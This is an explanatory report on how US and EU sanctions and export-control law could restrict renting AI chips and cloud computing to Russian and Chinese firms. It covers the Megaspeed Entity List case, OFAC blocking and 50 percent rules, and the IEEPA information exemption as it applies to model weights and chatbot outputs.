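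The European Commission's *EU adopts 19th package of sanctions against Russia* (2025) announced the EU's nineteenth sanctions package on October 23, 2025. The package newly bans providing two kinds of services to the Russian government and Russian entities. Crowell & Moring's *EU Adopts 19th Sanctions Package Against Russia* (2025) lists these as AI services, meaning access to models or to platforms for training and running them, and high-performance computing, including on GPUs. Both bans have applied since November 25, 2025.

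The Commission's FAQs give examples that closely match the rentals in Southeast Asia, including virtual machines with GPUs, "bare metal" servers that the customer controls directly, remote access to clusters, and time on supercomputers. A French provider that rents a GPU server to an ordinary company in Moscow now breaks EU law. An American provider doing the same does not seem to break the 2024 determination, though it might break another US rule.

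The EU's test for which customers are covered resembles OFAC's but depends on legal form. It covers entities "established in Russia," including their foreign branches, because a branch is legally part of its parent. It doesn't cover a subsidiary incorporated elsewhere unless the service is really for the Russian parent's benefit. The EU's ban also doesn't cover individuals in Russia, whereas OFAC's test covers any "person," including individuals.

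EU exceptions are slower to use than American ones. OFAC can publish a general license for everyone, but EU authorities cannot legally approve whole categories of transactions. A company has to apply to the authority of each member state from which it plans to provide the service. Authorities can approve AI and computing services for humanitarian work, for critical health and safety systems, and for Russian subsidiaries of companies from the EU or partner countries, among other purposes. They can also approve services that Russian nationals strictly need to contribute to international open-source projects.

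### Microsoft left before the American ban

In the best-documented withdrawal, Microsoft cut off its cloud services in Russia in March 2024. The US ban could not have caused this, because OFAC did not announce it until June. *Targeting Russia's IT Dependencies* (2024), published by the Institute for Financial Integrity, which trains compliance staff, attributes the withdrawal to EU sanctions. It also reports that Softline, a Russian IT company, advised users of Microsoft, Google and Amazon services to store their data on servers in Russia.

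The Russian government was already pushing companies toward domestic products. In May 2024 President Putin signed a decree requiring at least 80 percent of companies in key sectors to switch to Russian software by 2030. Russian law also required cloud providers to store data inside the country, but their data centers still depended on Western virtualization software and network equipment, according to a Stanford working group that the institute cites. With so many measures in effect, it is hard to say what the American ban added.

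This record is also a poor guide to a ban on renting AI chips. A company can move its files to a local server and, with more trouble, replace its accounting software, but it can't easily replace thousands of advanced GPUs, so a ban on renting them might do more damage than the ban on business software. However, Microsoft's customers in Russia depended on a Western company that could cut them off, while a Chinese company can often rent Nvidia chips from a non-American owner.

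The ban has outlasted the Biden administration. OFAC's *Russian Harmful Foreign Activities Sanctions* page, with entries up to May 18, 2026, still lists the IT determination and Executive Order 14071. OFAC later used the same order to ban petroleum services in January 2025. In March 2026, the Federal Register published OFAC's *General License No. 124A* (2026), which allows some of those services for two oil projects involving Kazakhstan.

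### A hypothetical determination for China

The Treasury has no equivalent ban on AI computing for China. To impose one, it would need a national emergency, declared by the president, that covers the threat. The Russian emergency could not be used, because IEEPA requires a new declaration for a new threat. The emergency behind the 2019 order on telecommunications and computing equipment would be an awkward basis, because it concerned what Americans buy from foreign adversaries, not what they sell to them. The president would probably declare a new emergency over China's use of advanced computing for military and surveillance purposes.

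A new executive order could copy Executive Order 14071 and let the Treasury ban the export of any category of services to China. The Treasury could then extend the ban quickly, but this would alarm American banks, law firms and engineering companies with Chinese clients, because it could ban their services at any time. An order limited to computing services would be easier to defend and less disruptive.

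The Treasury could define the service category by drawing on the EU's list of GPU virtual machines, bare-metal servers and access to clusters. It would also need to cover platforms for training models, as the EU does, because providers could otherwise sell the same computing power through them. The EU's category is very broad, however. It includes computing for industrial design and financial modeling and, as the Commission describes it, has no minimum performance level. For a trading partner as large as China, the Treasury might cover only chips that need a BIS license for export there, so that a Chinese architect, for example, could still rent an ordinary graphics card.

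The customer test would be harder to write. A test based on location, like the one for Russia, would cover INF Tech, the Shanghai company renting the chips in Jakarta. It would not necessarily cover a Singapore subsidiary of ByteDance that rents chips for its own business outside China. OFAC's rule about who ultimately benefits would help if the subsidiary sent the finished model to Beijing, but one model can serve users in China and Indonesia at the same time, and the provider may never learn where it goes. A test based on ownership or headquarters, like the one BIS has applied to chip purchases since 2023, would cover the subsidiary from the start, but providers would have to trace their customers' owners, and some harmless business abroad would become illegal. If the aim is to restrict China's large technology companies, a location test alone is probably too weak.

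Under either test, a determination on the Russian model would bind Amazon or Microsoft wherever they operated, but it would not ordinarily bind foreign suppliers such as Indosat in Jakarta or Datasection in Osaka. The government would again need BIS to control the hardware while the Treasury controlled the American services.

The exclusions would need more care than in the Russian case. American providers with long contracts like those in Southeast Asia would need time to end them. Companies from allied countries with engineering offices in China would want permission to keep using American clouds. An exclusion for chips that BIS has authorized would also make sense, since it would be inconsistent to stop a Chinese company from renting an H200 that BIS would let it buy.

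The Russia ban excludes entities that a US person owns or controls, which mainly protects the subsidiaries of American companies. The Treasury could not safely copy this exclusion into a new ban, because INF Tech's founder, Qi Yuan, is a US citizen, and the exclusion would exempt the company if Qi controls it.

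## Putting one company on a list, and what each list forbids

A ban on a category of services, like the Treasury's ban for Russia, applies to every customer in the country. The government can also act against a single company by name. The Commerce Department does this mainly with the Entity List, and the Treasury has several lists of its own. The lists differ greatly in what they forbid. Commerce added Megaspeed International to the Entity List on November 23, 2026. Megaspeed is a Singapore company that rents out Nvidia chips in Southeast Asian data centers.

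### The investigations of Megaspeed

Megaspeed began in 2015 as 7Road International and changed its name in March 2023. *Megaspeed on US blacklist* (Liang, 2026) cites Bloomberg's finding that the company and its affiliates had imported at least $4.6 billion of Nvidia hardware by November 2025. Bloomberg called Megaspeed a spinoff of a Chinese gaming company and the largest buyer of Nvidia chips in Southeast Asia.

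US investigators suspect that some of those chips ended up in China. Megaspeed also rented chips in Malaysia and elsewhere to Chinese companies, but the case is about smuggling, not those rentals.

Commerce opened its investigation of Megaspeed in 2024, according to a joint statement with the Justice Department reported in *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (Associated Press, via ABC News, 2026). In May 2025, Commerce asked Nvidia for records of its sales to Megaspeed. The next month, Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list, and Commerce agents inspected Megaspeed's sites with Singapore police and interviewed one of its executives, Alice Huang. The Justice Department then took the lead in a criminal investigation. Singapore has investigated possible false declarations about servers shipped through the country to Malaysia.

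Megaspeed denies wrongdoing. *US blacklists Megaspeed, targeting firm central to Nvidia crisis* (2026) reports that the company has said it complies with all US and local laws on shipments of advanced technology. The Straits Times' *US blacklists S’pore-based chip firm Megaspeed linked to Nvidia scandal* (2026) reports that it has described its work as "lawful business." On November 12, 2026, its chairman, Tan Yong Pong, announced that a US law firm would count all of Megaspeed's graphics processors and check its compliance with export controls. *Megaspeed* (2026), an AFP report in The New Indian Express, describes the company as still investigating whether it complied.

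### The dispute over delay

Commerce listed Megaspeed seventeen months after Nvidia decided to stop selling to it. In October 2025, Senator Tom Cotton wrote to Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick to request an investigation, according to a press release that swark.today published as *Senator Cotton Requests Investigation into Megaspeed for Skirting U.S. Export Laws* (2025). Commerce had already opened one the year before. The case became a national scandal in November 2026, when Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned over a relationship with Alice Huang, whom US intelligence agencies reportedly suspected of working for China. Beijing called the spying claims "groundless," and Nvidia's board reinstated Jensen Huang hours before Commerce announced the listing.

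Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent blamed Commerce for the delay, telling CNBC that four departments had wanted Megaspeed listed for months but that "commerce has the pen," according to Stanciuc (2026), in *US blacklists Megaspeed*. Axios reported that Bessent had confronted Lutnick at the White House about the delay, but Commerce denies this. Senator Pete Ricketts said that the State, Treasury and War Departments had supported the listing.

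The formal procedure makes the delay harder to explain. An interagency committee decides who goes on the Entity List. Commerce chairs it, and the other members are State, Defense (now also called the War Department), Energy and, where appropriate, the Treasury. The committee adds companies by majority vote and removes them only by unanimous vote (BIS, 2025). If Bessent's count was right and the Treasury had a vote, the other departments could have outvoted Commerce. But Commerce, through BIS, also runs the investigation and publishes the rule, so it can delay a listing that a majority supports.

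President Trump suggested that Lutnick may have held back to avoid a "blow up" with China. If so, Lutnick delayed listing a fairly obscure Singapore company for the sake of trade diplomacy, and the same concern would weigh far more heavily against sanctions on Alibaba or Tencent.

### What the listing forbids

BIS justified the listing by citing a "significant risk" that the seven companies were helping, or would help, divert advanced chips to unauthorized users. Bot Mutiny's *Megaspeed Added to U.S. Entity List by Commerce* (2026), a blog post about the rule, points out that BIS did not have to prove that any diversion had occurred and did not say that one had. The post also found no report of criminal charges against Megaspeed. Because the burden of proof is low, BIS can act before a prosecution is finished, and it can do so without first asking for public comments.

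Anyone now needs a license to send Megaspeed an item subject to the EAR, and BIS will presume that it should refuse. The requirement covers exports from the United States, reexports from other countries and transfers within a country. A Malaysian dealer who wants to sell a used Nvidia server to Megaspeed's Malaysian subsidiary therefore needs a license from BIS. Since Nvidia had stopped selling to Megaspeed in 2025, the listing probably matters most for server makers, resellers and owners of second-hand equipment.

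It does not require Megaspeed to return the chips it already has or switch them off. Stanciuc notes that listed companies struggle to get spare parts and updates for such equipment, so a cluster may slowly lose capacity as components fail. This restricts little in the short run, because a data center can work around many failures and a chip may remain useful for years.

Different rules apply to chips that were shipped illegally. The EAR's General Prohibition Ten bars anyone from buying, financing, using or servicing an item if they know its export broke the rules. A Malaysian engineer who repairs a server after learning that it entered the country on a false declaration could break US law, whether or not BIS has listed the owner. The prohibition gives Megaspeed's customers no reason to leave if the chips they use were shipped lawfully.

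The Entity List does not freeze money. A tenant may pay Megaspeed in dollars, and an American bank may process the payment, provided the bank is not knowingly financing an illegal export. American companies may also sell Megaspeed legal advice, computing power (under BIS's 2009 opinion) and other services that involve no controlled item. Megaspeed may keep renting out the chips it has. However, BIS warns that transactions "of any nature" with a listed company carry a red flag, and many banks and suppliers will refuse business that the law still allows.

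A week earlier, in *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), BIS had tightened the rules on new chips for data centers like Megaspeed's and said that foreigners who evade the rules could be put on the Entity List, among other consequences.

### The tenant on the list

One of the seven listed companies, Apex Enterprise Solutions, belongs to Alibaba. *US blacklists Alibaba’s Singapore unit Apex over its Megaspeed ties* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes Apex's role using corporate records that Bloomberg obtained. Apex signed a service agreement with Megaspeed in January 2024 and paid it up to nearly $474 million in advance that June. Megaspeed began importing Nvidia chips within a week. A person close to Alibaba told Bloomberg that the agreement was to rent AI computing power and that the payment was a deposit, which new cloud companies often collect before buying chips.

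*Alibaba disputes US blacklisting of Singapore subsidiary over chip rerouting risks* (Liang, 2026) reports that Megaspeed's Malaysian subsidiary, Speedmatrix, pledged computer and network equipment to Apex as security. If that equipment included advanced Nvidia servers, Apex would have needed a BIS license to take possession of them even before the listing, because Apex's parent is headquartered in China.

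Alibaba calls the listing "erroneous," says that Apex "has never diverted" restricted chips, and promises to use all legal avenues to challenge the listing. Commerce has not published its specific findings on Apex. The listing does little to stop Apex from renting computing power, since a rental is not an export to the customer. Apex could look for another provider, and Alibaba, which BIS did not list, could sign the next contract through a different subsidiary.

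The Malaysian government went further than BIS. On November 24, its trade ministry said it would advise every Malaysian data center "not to host, lease space to, (or) provide services to" the seven companies, Hürriyet Daily News reports in *Malaysia advises data centers to cut links with US blacklisted firms*. The advice could affect machines already running. Tan Ai Leng (2026), in *Malaysia to put data centres on alert over US-blacklisted firms*, cites a New York Times report that Speedmatrix operated Nvidia chips for Alibaba in a Johor data center owned by the Malaysian company YTL. If YTL withdrew the floor space and power, Speedmatrix would have to move the servers or shut them down. The advice is not a legal ban, but a data center that hopes to buy more American chips has good reason to follow it.

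### What blocking would have added

OFAC could have acted against many more of Megaspeed's dealings if it had a legal basis for blocking the company. When OFAC puts a company on its main list, the Specially Designated Nationals (SDN) List, US persons must freeze any of the company's property they hold and report it to OFAC within ten business days. If Megaspeed were listed, an American cloud provider that found a Megaspeed account would have to cut off access and hold any prepaid balance in a blocked account, since even a refund would be a forbidden transfer. Americans could not maintain Megaspeed's clusters or rent computing from it. General licenses would still allow some legal services.

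Blocking Megaspeed would first affect a Malaysian landlord or a Chinese tenant through their dollar payments. OFAC could not seize the servers in Johor, and blocking does not directly bind the landlord or the tenant. But most international dollar payments pass through a bank in the United States, and IEEPA makes it illegal for anyone, including foreigners, to cause a US person to violate sanctions. In 2017, CSE Global, a Singapore engineering company, and its subsidiary CSE TransTel agreed to pay OFAC about $12 million after TransTel made dollar payments to suppliers for work in Iran. TransTel was not a US person, but OFAC held that it had caused banks to export financial services illegally. A landlord who accepted dollars from a blocked Megaspeed would run a similar risk.

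Paying in yuan or ringgit could avoid the American bank, but not the threat of secondary sanctions. Most blocking orders let OFAC block anyone who materially supports a blocked company, including by supplying goods or services. Under some programs, mainly those for Iran, North Korea and Russia, the Treasury can cut a foreign bank off from its American accounts for handling certain business. Few banks in Singapore or Malaysia would accept that risk for one customer. Blocking could therefore leave Megaspeed's data centers unused, even though OFAC has no direct control over the machines.

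The Treasury could have used this power without waiting for Commerce, but it needed an executive order that covered the case. Its existing orders on cyberattacks, Russia and Iran do not obviously cover a company suspected of sending chips to China. Without evidence linking Megaspeed to one of those three, the president would have had to issue a new order, whereas BIS could list the company under its ordinary statute.

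### Two blocked companies and their cloud access

OFAC blocked Integrity Technology Group, a Beijing cybersecurity company, on January 3, 2025 for supporting Flax Typhoon, a Chinese state hacking group. The company had run a network of more than 200,000 hijacked routers, cameras and other devices, which the FBI disrupted in September 2024. American agencies traced its control of the network to IP addresses at China Unicom, a Chinese state telecommunications company. OFAC mentioned no American cloud accounts when it announced the sanctions, and the company's operations did not seem to depend on any, so the case shows little about how blocking affects a large cloud customer.

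Funnull Technology is a closer comparison. OFAC blocked the Philippines-based company and its administrator, Liu Lizhi, a Chinese national, on May 29, 2025. Funnull bought internet addresses in bulk from large cloud companies and resold them to criminals who hosted fake investment sites. The Treasury linked it to more than $200 million in losses reported by American victims.

The cloud companies had begun to act before the sanctions. In January 2025 the security firm Silent Push reported that Funnull had rented more than 1,200 IP addresses from Amazon and nearly 200 from Microsoft. The providers had already taken down nearly all of them, but Funnull kept acquiring new ones, and Amazon said that Funnull had used fraudulent accounts. After the designation, American companies were legally required to cut Funnull off, but they still had to identify which accounts belonged to it. In July 2025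 the journalist Brian Krebs reported that Liu still had accounts at several American technology companies, including GitHub and PayPal.

A company renting chips would find it harder to hide this way. A contract for 2,300 Blackwell chips involves lawyers, deposits and months of planning, so nobody can rent that many with a stolen credit card. But a blocked company could still have a broker sign the contract.

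### Who counts as part of a listed company

OFAC treats a company as blocked if blocked persons own 50 percent or more of it, even if the company itself is not on a list. It counts indirect stakes and adds all blocked owners' stakes together. If one blocked company owns 30 percent of a cloud reseller and another owns 20 percent, the reseller is blocked. If blocked persons control a company but own only 49 percent of it, the company is not automatically blocked, though OFAC advises caution.

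In 2023 Microsoft agreed to pay OFAC about $3 million for selling software and related services to sanctioned customers, many of them in Russia. It had often sold through resellers that did not tell it who the final customers were, and its screening had missed companies that were blocked only because of who owned them.

BIS traditionally treated subsidiaries as separate companies and had to list each one by name. It listed Inspur, the Chinese server maker, in March 2023 but did not list six of Inspur's subsidiaries until March 2025. In those two years, the subsidiaries could buy many American items that Inspur could not, although BIS told exporters to treat a subsidiary's tie to a listed parent as a red flag.

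In September 2025 BIS adopted its own 50 percent rule, the affiliates rule. It extended license requirements to companies that are at least half owned, directly or indirectly, by parties on the Entity List, BIS's list of military end users or certain OFAC lists. Like OFAC, BIS added separate stakes together. It went further than OFAC by requiring exporters who knew that a listed party held a stake, but did not know its size, to determine the size or get a license.

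The rule was in force for about six weeks. BIS suspended it for a year from November 10, 2025, as part of a trade truce reached after China retaliated with controls on rare earths. BIS's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) extended the suspension through January 10, 2027. The rule will take effect again after that date unless BIS postpones or changes it.

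Because the affiliates rule was suspended, BIS had to name Megaspeed's parent, Swiftdata, and each subsidiary individually. If Swiftdata forms another subsidiary, the new company is not automatically covered, though a supplier that knows the subsidiary is buying for Megaspeed still needs a license. If the rule were in force, the new subsidiary would be covered as soon as it was formed.

Neither 50 percent rule extends restrictions from a company to its owners, so listing or blocking Apex does not restrict Alibaba or Alibaba's other subsidiaries. The rules also do not cover a new company in which the listed parties hold no shares, even if the same people control it.

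### The Treasury's securities-only list

The Treasury's Non-SDN Chinese Military-Industrial Complex Companies List restricts investment in the companies it names but does not affect their access to cloud computing. It includes Huawei, the chipmaker SMIC and SenseTime, an AI company known for facial recognition. US persons may not buy or sell the listed companies' publicly traded securities, or any securities that derive from those securities or give investors exposure to them. President Trump created the ban in November 2020, and President Biden revised it in June 2021.

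The list bars an American pension fund from buying SenseTime's shares, but it does not prevent an American cloud provider from renting SenseTime a thousand GPUs. OFAC does not apply its 50 percent rule to this list, so the restrictions cover subsidiaries only if OFAC names them. Even the effect on fundraising can be modest. OFAC listed SenseTime in December 2021, days before its planned share sale in Hong Kong. The company postponed the sale, excluded American investors and raised about $740 million before the end of the month.

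Another list, the Pentagon's 1260H list, names companies it considers Chinese military companies. It mainly restricts the Pentagon's purchasing and its contractors. The Pentagon added Alibaba in June 2026, and Alibaba sued. In October, a federal judge in California blocked part of the related restrictions on lobbying, according to *阿里巴巴回应子公司被列入美实体清单* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网.

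### Why the Treasury has not blocked the largest companies

The Treasury does not publish its reasons for not listing a company, so the evidence comes from officials' remarks and press reports. In January 2021 the first Trump administration considered adding Alibaba, Tencent and Baidu to the securities list and decided against it. The Wall Street Journal reported that officials had weighed the companies' alleged military ties against the economic impact of a ban, and Reuters reported that Treasury Secretary Steven Mnuchin had pushed back against the plan. Alibaba and Tencent together were then worth more than $1 trillion, and many American funds held their shares. If the economic harm was too great for an investment ban, it would have been a stronger argument against blocking, which also forbids services and trade.

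Reuters reported that the administration had also considered blocking Huawei in 2019 but shelved the idea. Officials had milder measures available in both cases. They put Huawei on the Entity List in May 2019 and imposed no new restriction on the three internet companies.

More recent statements point to relations with Beijing. After trade talks in Geneva in May 2025, Bessent said that "neither side wants a decoupling." In November 2026, Trump said while discussing the Megaspeed dispute that the United States had "a very good relationship with China right now." Bessent's criticism of Commerce shows that the Treasury can favor action against a particular intermediary without wanting to cut off China's largest companies.

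The Treasury also learned how disruptive blocking a major supplier can be when it blocked Rusal, a Russian company that produced about 6 percent of the world's aluminum, in 2018. The metal's price rose by about 30 percent in two weeks. OFAC repeatedly extended the deadline for customers to wind down their contracts, and it removed Rusal from the list in January 2019, after the company's owner, Oleg Deripaska, agreed to reduce his stake. Blocking Alibaba would similarly affect much more than AI training. It would also block Alibaba's majority-owned subsidiaries and the payments of American merchants who sell through its shopping sites, and American shareholders would need a license to sell their stock.

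OFAC could exempt most of this business with general licenses. It would be simpler to create a new list that forbids only selling AI computing services to the named companies, much as the securities list forbids only investment. Alibaba could then keep its bank accounts and its American merchants but would lose access to Amazon's and Microsoft's GPUs. The president would have to issue a new order to create this list, and the ban would not apply to companies that rent out GPUs, such as Megaspeed.

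## The information exemption and other legal limits on sanctions

Any Treasury ban on selling AI computing to China, whether it covered the whole country or only named companies, would rest on IEEPA. The statute gives the president broad power over foreign transactions, but under the U.S. Code's *Presidential authorities* section, the president may not "regulate or prohibit, directly or indirectly" four kinds: personal communications, humanitarian donations, information and travel. In 2020 the exemption for information helped defeat an order that would have stopped American companies from hosting a Chinese-owned app.

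### What Congress exempted, and why

The exemption for personal communications, which dates from 1977, covers letters, telegrams, phone calls and other personal messages that do not involve "a transfer of anything of value." It protects an email to a cousin in Tehran, but probably not renting chips through the cloud, because the customer pays for them.

Congress added the exemption for information in 1988. Before then, a federal court in Pennsylvania recounted in *Marland v. Trump* (2020), the government had seized shipments of magazines and books from embargoed countries, and the Treasury had restricted how Americans could pay for publications from Cuba. The Berman Amendment, named after its sponsor, Representative Howard Berman, listed publications, films, photographs, tapes and other informational materials. Morgan Lewis' *OFAC Signals Policy Change on Holding Conferences with Sanctioned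 Speakers* (2024) explains that Congress widened the exemption in 1994 through the Free Trade in Ideas Act. It now covers the import and export of any "information or informational materials," commercial or not, "regardless of format or medium of transmission."

An executive order can override the exemption for donations, and many do, but it cannot override the other three. According to TURBOFAC, a database of sanctions guidance, those three apply to many sanctions programs even where the order does not mention them.

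The information exemption does not protect exports that the government controlled under two sections of the old export control statute, or acts that the espionage laws forbid. Congress repealed those two sections when it passed ECRA in 2018, but did not update the cross-reference. A company could therefore argue that the export control exclusion no longer applies to anything. The government would answer that ECRA continued the same controls under a new name. The government's reading makes more practical sense, but the company's is closer to the words of the statute.

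### Finished works and works made to order

OFAC reads the exemption as protecting works that already exist. Its rules, such as *Exempt transactions* in the Code of Federal Regulations, exclude materials "not fully created" at the time of the transaction. An American distributor may buy a finished film from a sanctioned country but needs permission to commission one.

OFAC also excludes "substantive or artistic alteration or enhancement" of an existing work from the exemption. Smaller tasks are exempt because they are incidental to distributing the work. TURBOFAC's *OFAC Examples of Transactions Exempt as Incident to Underlying Informational Materials Transactions* gives some kinds of peer review and style editing as examples.

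TURBOFAC's *OFAC Notable Applications of Definition of Information or Informational Materials* points out that OFAC has excluded whole categories from the exemption, although the text of IEEPA sets no such limit. A federal appeals court nevertheless deferred to OFAC's interpretation in 2011, when it upheld the conviction of Ali Amirnazmi, a chemical engineer who had marketed software to Iranian companies. The law then required such deference when a statute was ambiguous. The Supreme Court ended that requirement in 2024, so another court might now decide for itself what "informational materials" means.

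### Iran's embargo leaves the internet open

OFAC bars Americans from supplying almost all goods and services to Iran, but it allows some internet services. In 2010 it allowed free software and services for personal communication, such as email and chat. General License D added paid versions in 2013.

OFAC replaced this with General License D-2 in September 2022, during protests over the death in custody of Mahsa Amini. The U.S. Treasury said it wanted to help Iranians counter their government's surveillance and censorship. In May 2024, OFAC's *Iranian Transactions and Sanctions Regulations* (2024) made the terms of D-2 part of the permanent rules.

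D-2 was the first of these licenses to mention cloud services explicitly. An American provider may sell people in Iran cloud services that support internet communication, which includes social media, video calls, online games, e-learning and automated translation. It may also sell them cloud services that support anything else the Iran rules permit or exempt, such as a news site or the sale of medicine.

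Under the license, the Iranian government may use only services that are free and open to the public, and blocked persons may not receive any services. An American provider may not host the website of a commercial company in Iran or supply payroll software, because OFAC (2024) does not regard payroll programs as communication tools.

Often the provider's direct customer is a company outside Iran that has Iranian users. The provider must then use information it gets in the ordinary course of business to check that the customer is not blocked and that the customer's service is of a permitted kind. OFAC does not generally expect the provider to investigate each Iranian user. This duty is much lighter than tracing who owns the tenant of a GPU cluster.

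OFAC's guidance on these cloud services does not discuss GPU rentals. Someone in Isfahan who rented a GPU to run a free translation tool could argue that the license covers the rental, but a company training a general-purpose model could hardly claim that the training supports communication. OFAC has been wary of supplying computing power even through consumer hardware. Since June 2024, the license has excluded laptops and tablets that exceed one weighted teraflop, a measure of processing speed, because OFAC was concerned that someone could connect many of them into a powerful computer.

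The license has so far stayed in force even though policy toward Iran has become much harsher. In August and September 2026, OFAC suspended eight general licenses, for activities including academic exchanges, sports and personal remittances, along with its licensing policy on aircraft safety. OFAC's *Suspension of Certain Iranian Transactions and Sanctions Regulations General Licenses* (2026) does not include the internet license. But anyone who needs individual permission, such as an Iranian developer seeking American hosting for anti-surveillance software, is now less likely to get it. OFAC's default since September 10 has been to refuse Iran applications, with exceptions for cases such as risks to life, according to Mr. Sanctions' blog post *September 10, 2026* (2026).

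Much of D-2 goes further than IEEPA requires, so the Treasury could withdraw those parts. The Treasury's Iran sanctions prohibit a cloud service unless a license or exemption covers it, whereas its Russia determination prohibits only services in named categories. A ban limited to AI computing for China would resemble the Russian model and would need fewer licenses than the Iranian one to keep ordinary people online.

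### The orders against TikTok and WeChat

In August 2020 President Trump used IEEPA against the Chinese-owned video app TikTok and messaging app WeChat. He relied on the emergency he had declared in 2019 over foreign technology in American networks. He ordered the commerce secretary to decide which transactions to forbid.

The secretary listed five types of prohibited transactions for TikTok. Apple and Google would have to stop offering the app and its updates on September 27. From November 12, American companies would be barred from hosting TikTok's data, speeding up its delivery, carrying its traffic under direct contracts or using its code in other software. The restrictions on WeChat were similar and also covered payments. An American cloud provider would therefore have had to stop serving TikTok, much as it would have to stop serving a Chinese AI company under a ban on computing services.

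Judge Carl Nichols of the federal district court in Washington blocked the download ban on September 27. Law Street Media's *Here We Go Again* reports that he found the ban probably exceeded IEEPA in two ways, by regulating informational materials and by regulating personal communications. The government had argued that the espionage exception applied. According to Axios' *Unsealed opinion* (2020), Nichols thought it "not plausible" that users' films, photos, art or even personal information fell under the Espionage Act.

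On October 30, the Pennsylvania court in *Marland*, a case brought by TikTok creators, blocked the restrictions. The government said it was regulating business dealings, not videos. The court answered that this reading ignored Congress's "deliberate insertion of the word 'indirectly' into IEEPA" (quoted in ASIL Insights, 2021). In December, Nichols blocked the remaining four restrictions in *TikTok Inc. v. Trump* (2020), in the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia. He focused more on the government's aims, which included stopping exports of data to China and imports of propaganda, both of which concerned the exchange of information.

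On September 19, Magistrate Judge Laurel Beeler in San Francisco blocked the WeChat restrictions nationwide at the request of the app's users. O'Melveny's *Preliminary Injunctions Delay Implementation of Commerce Department Orders Targeting TikTok and WeChat* reports that the users had also invoked IEEPA, but Beeler relied instead on "serious questions" under the First Amendment. According to NDTV, she found that the ban burdened "substantially more speech than is necessary," especially because the users had no real substitute for WeChat.

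These were all preliminary rulings by trial courts. The government appealed, but President Biden revoked the orders in June 2021 before any appeals court had decided the main questions. The rulings still show that the exemption applies to any order based on IEEPA, even when Commerce enforces it instead of the Treasury. Congress can avoid the exemption by passing a new law, as it did in 2024 when it forbade American companies to host TikTok unless its Chinese owner sold it. The Supreme Court upheld that law against a First Amendment challenge in January 2025.

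### Computing time, a model's answers and model weights

No court has decided how the information exemption applies to AI. It may apply differently to the rental of a chip, the output of a model that runs on someone else's servers, and the model's weights, which are the numbers it learns in training.

Bare computing time has the weakest claim to the information exemption. Selling it is like renting out a printing press, and IEEPA does not exempt a machine because it produces books. *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, a Harvard Law Review blog essay about the legal dispute over Anthropic's AI models, cites OFAC's existing ban on some cloud services for Russia as an example of how IEEPA reaches further than export controls.

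A tenant could still rely on the word "indirectly" and argue that the ban indirectly prevents an export of information, because a tenant that can't rent the chips can't train a model on them and take the finished file home. But OFAC's rule requires the file to exist before the transaction, and the tenant hasn't trained the model yet. The argument would also exempt many other services, since most office work ends in a document. A court would probably reject the argument when the service is used for training.

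The argument that the information exemption covers cloud rentals would be more persuasive if the tenant used the chips to serve the public. If a Chinese company rented American GPUs to run a chatbot for users in the United States, banning the rental would cut Americans off from a source of text and images, much as the ban on hosting TikTok would have. The users might also have a First Amendment claim like the one in the WeChat case. A ban limited to training would be easier to defend against both arguments, though providers can't always tell whether a customer is training a model or running one for users.

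The Harvard essay calls Anthropic's Fable model and its answers "arguably informational materials" and notes that Legion Legaltech has made this argument in a lawsuit. The answers are text, and IEEPA's exemption covers information in any format. But the model writes each answer only after a user asks for it, which looks like work made to order. One reply is that an online database also assembles its results on request, though from existing material. A chatbot's answer is less clearly an existing work, because its sentences may be new.

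Model weights are finished files, so OFAC's rule about existing works is less of an obstacle to exempting them. Weights published for anyone to download have the best claim to the exemption. TURBOFAC notes that software can qualify if it is not subject to the EAR, and the EAR generally do not cover published software. Unpublished weights have a weaker claim. The legal scholar Alan Rozenshtein, whom the Harvard essay cites, considers them "the actual technology item itself," which would bring them under the EAR. The government could then argue that the weights fall within the exception for controlled exports, but that exception still refers to the repealed sections.

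This could matter on the day a ban took effect, when a Chinese customer might have one finished model and one half-trained model on an American server. The customer would have a fair argument for downloading the finished model, particularly if it had already published the weights, but not for renting the chips for another month to finish training the other.

### What the tariff ruling means for a ban on services

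In 2025 President Trump used IEEPA to impose tariffs on imports from nearly every country. Several small businesses and twelve states sued. On February 20, 2026, the U.S. Supreme Court ruled 6–3 in *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump* that IEEPA does not authorize tariffs.

The government had relied on the president's power under IEEPA to "regulate" the "importation" of foreign property. Chief Justice John Roberts answered that a tariff is a tax, that the Constitution gives the power to tax to Congress, and that Congress grants tariff powers explicitly when it wants to. IEEPA uses nine verbs to describe the president's powers, including "regulate," "prevent" and "prohibit," but none of them refers to raising revenue.

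A ban on cloud services is not a tax, and Roberts gave "prohibiting transactions" as an example of what IEEPA's nine verbs allow. The Court also said it was not defining the limits of the power to regulate imports. The Regulatory Review's *Trade Regulation by Emergency* (2026) calls the holding "narrow, but significant," and its narrowness matters more for sanctions on services. But the ruling would be a serious obstacle if the president used IEEPA to charge a fee on each chip rental instead of banning the rentals.

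Part of Roberts's reasoning could apply beyond tariffs. He invoked the major questions doctrine, under which a court expects Congress to grant clearly any power of vast economic importance that an agency or president claims. He also found it significant that no president had used IEEPA for tariffs in half a century. Only Justices Gorsuch and Barrett joined this part. The U.S. Supreme Court's opinions show that the other three justices in the majority thought ordinary methods of reading a statute were enough to decide the case, and that the three dissenters would have upheld the tariffs.

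Opponents of a broad cloud order, such as one requiring a license for every foreign customer of every American provider, would cite Roberts's opinion. A ban on AI computing for one country would be legally safer, because presidents have long used IEEPA to forbid services to particular countries.

### Emergencies rarely end

An emergency under IEEPA lapses after a year unless the president renews it, which presidents usually do. The emergency over Zimbabwe began in March 2003, and the U.S. Code lists a renewal for every year from 2004 to 2022. The first IEEPA emergency, which President Carter declared over the hostage crisis in Iran in 1979, is still in force.

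Congress can end an emergency only by enacting a joint resolution. The president can veto it, so Congress would normally need two-thirds of both houses. Until 1985 the statute let Congress end an emergency without the president's signature, but Congress changed this after the Supreme Court ruled such legislative vetoes unconstitutional. A president who declared an emergency over Chinese computing could keep it going against the wishes of most legislators, but a later president could let it lapse.

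Courts seldom question whether a threat is really an emergency. In the tariff case, the government argued that courts could not review the emergency declaration at all, and the justices decided the case without settling this. Judges are more willing to ask whether IEEPA's text allows a measure, as the TikTok and tariff cases show. If the government relied on classified evidence, IEEPA lets it show that evidence to the judge but not to the company challenging the measure.

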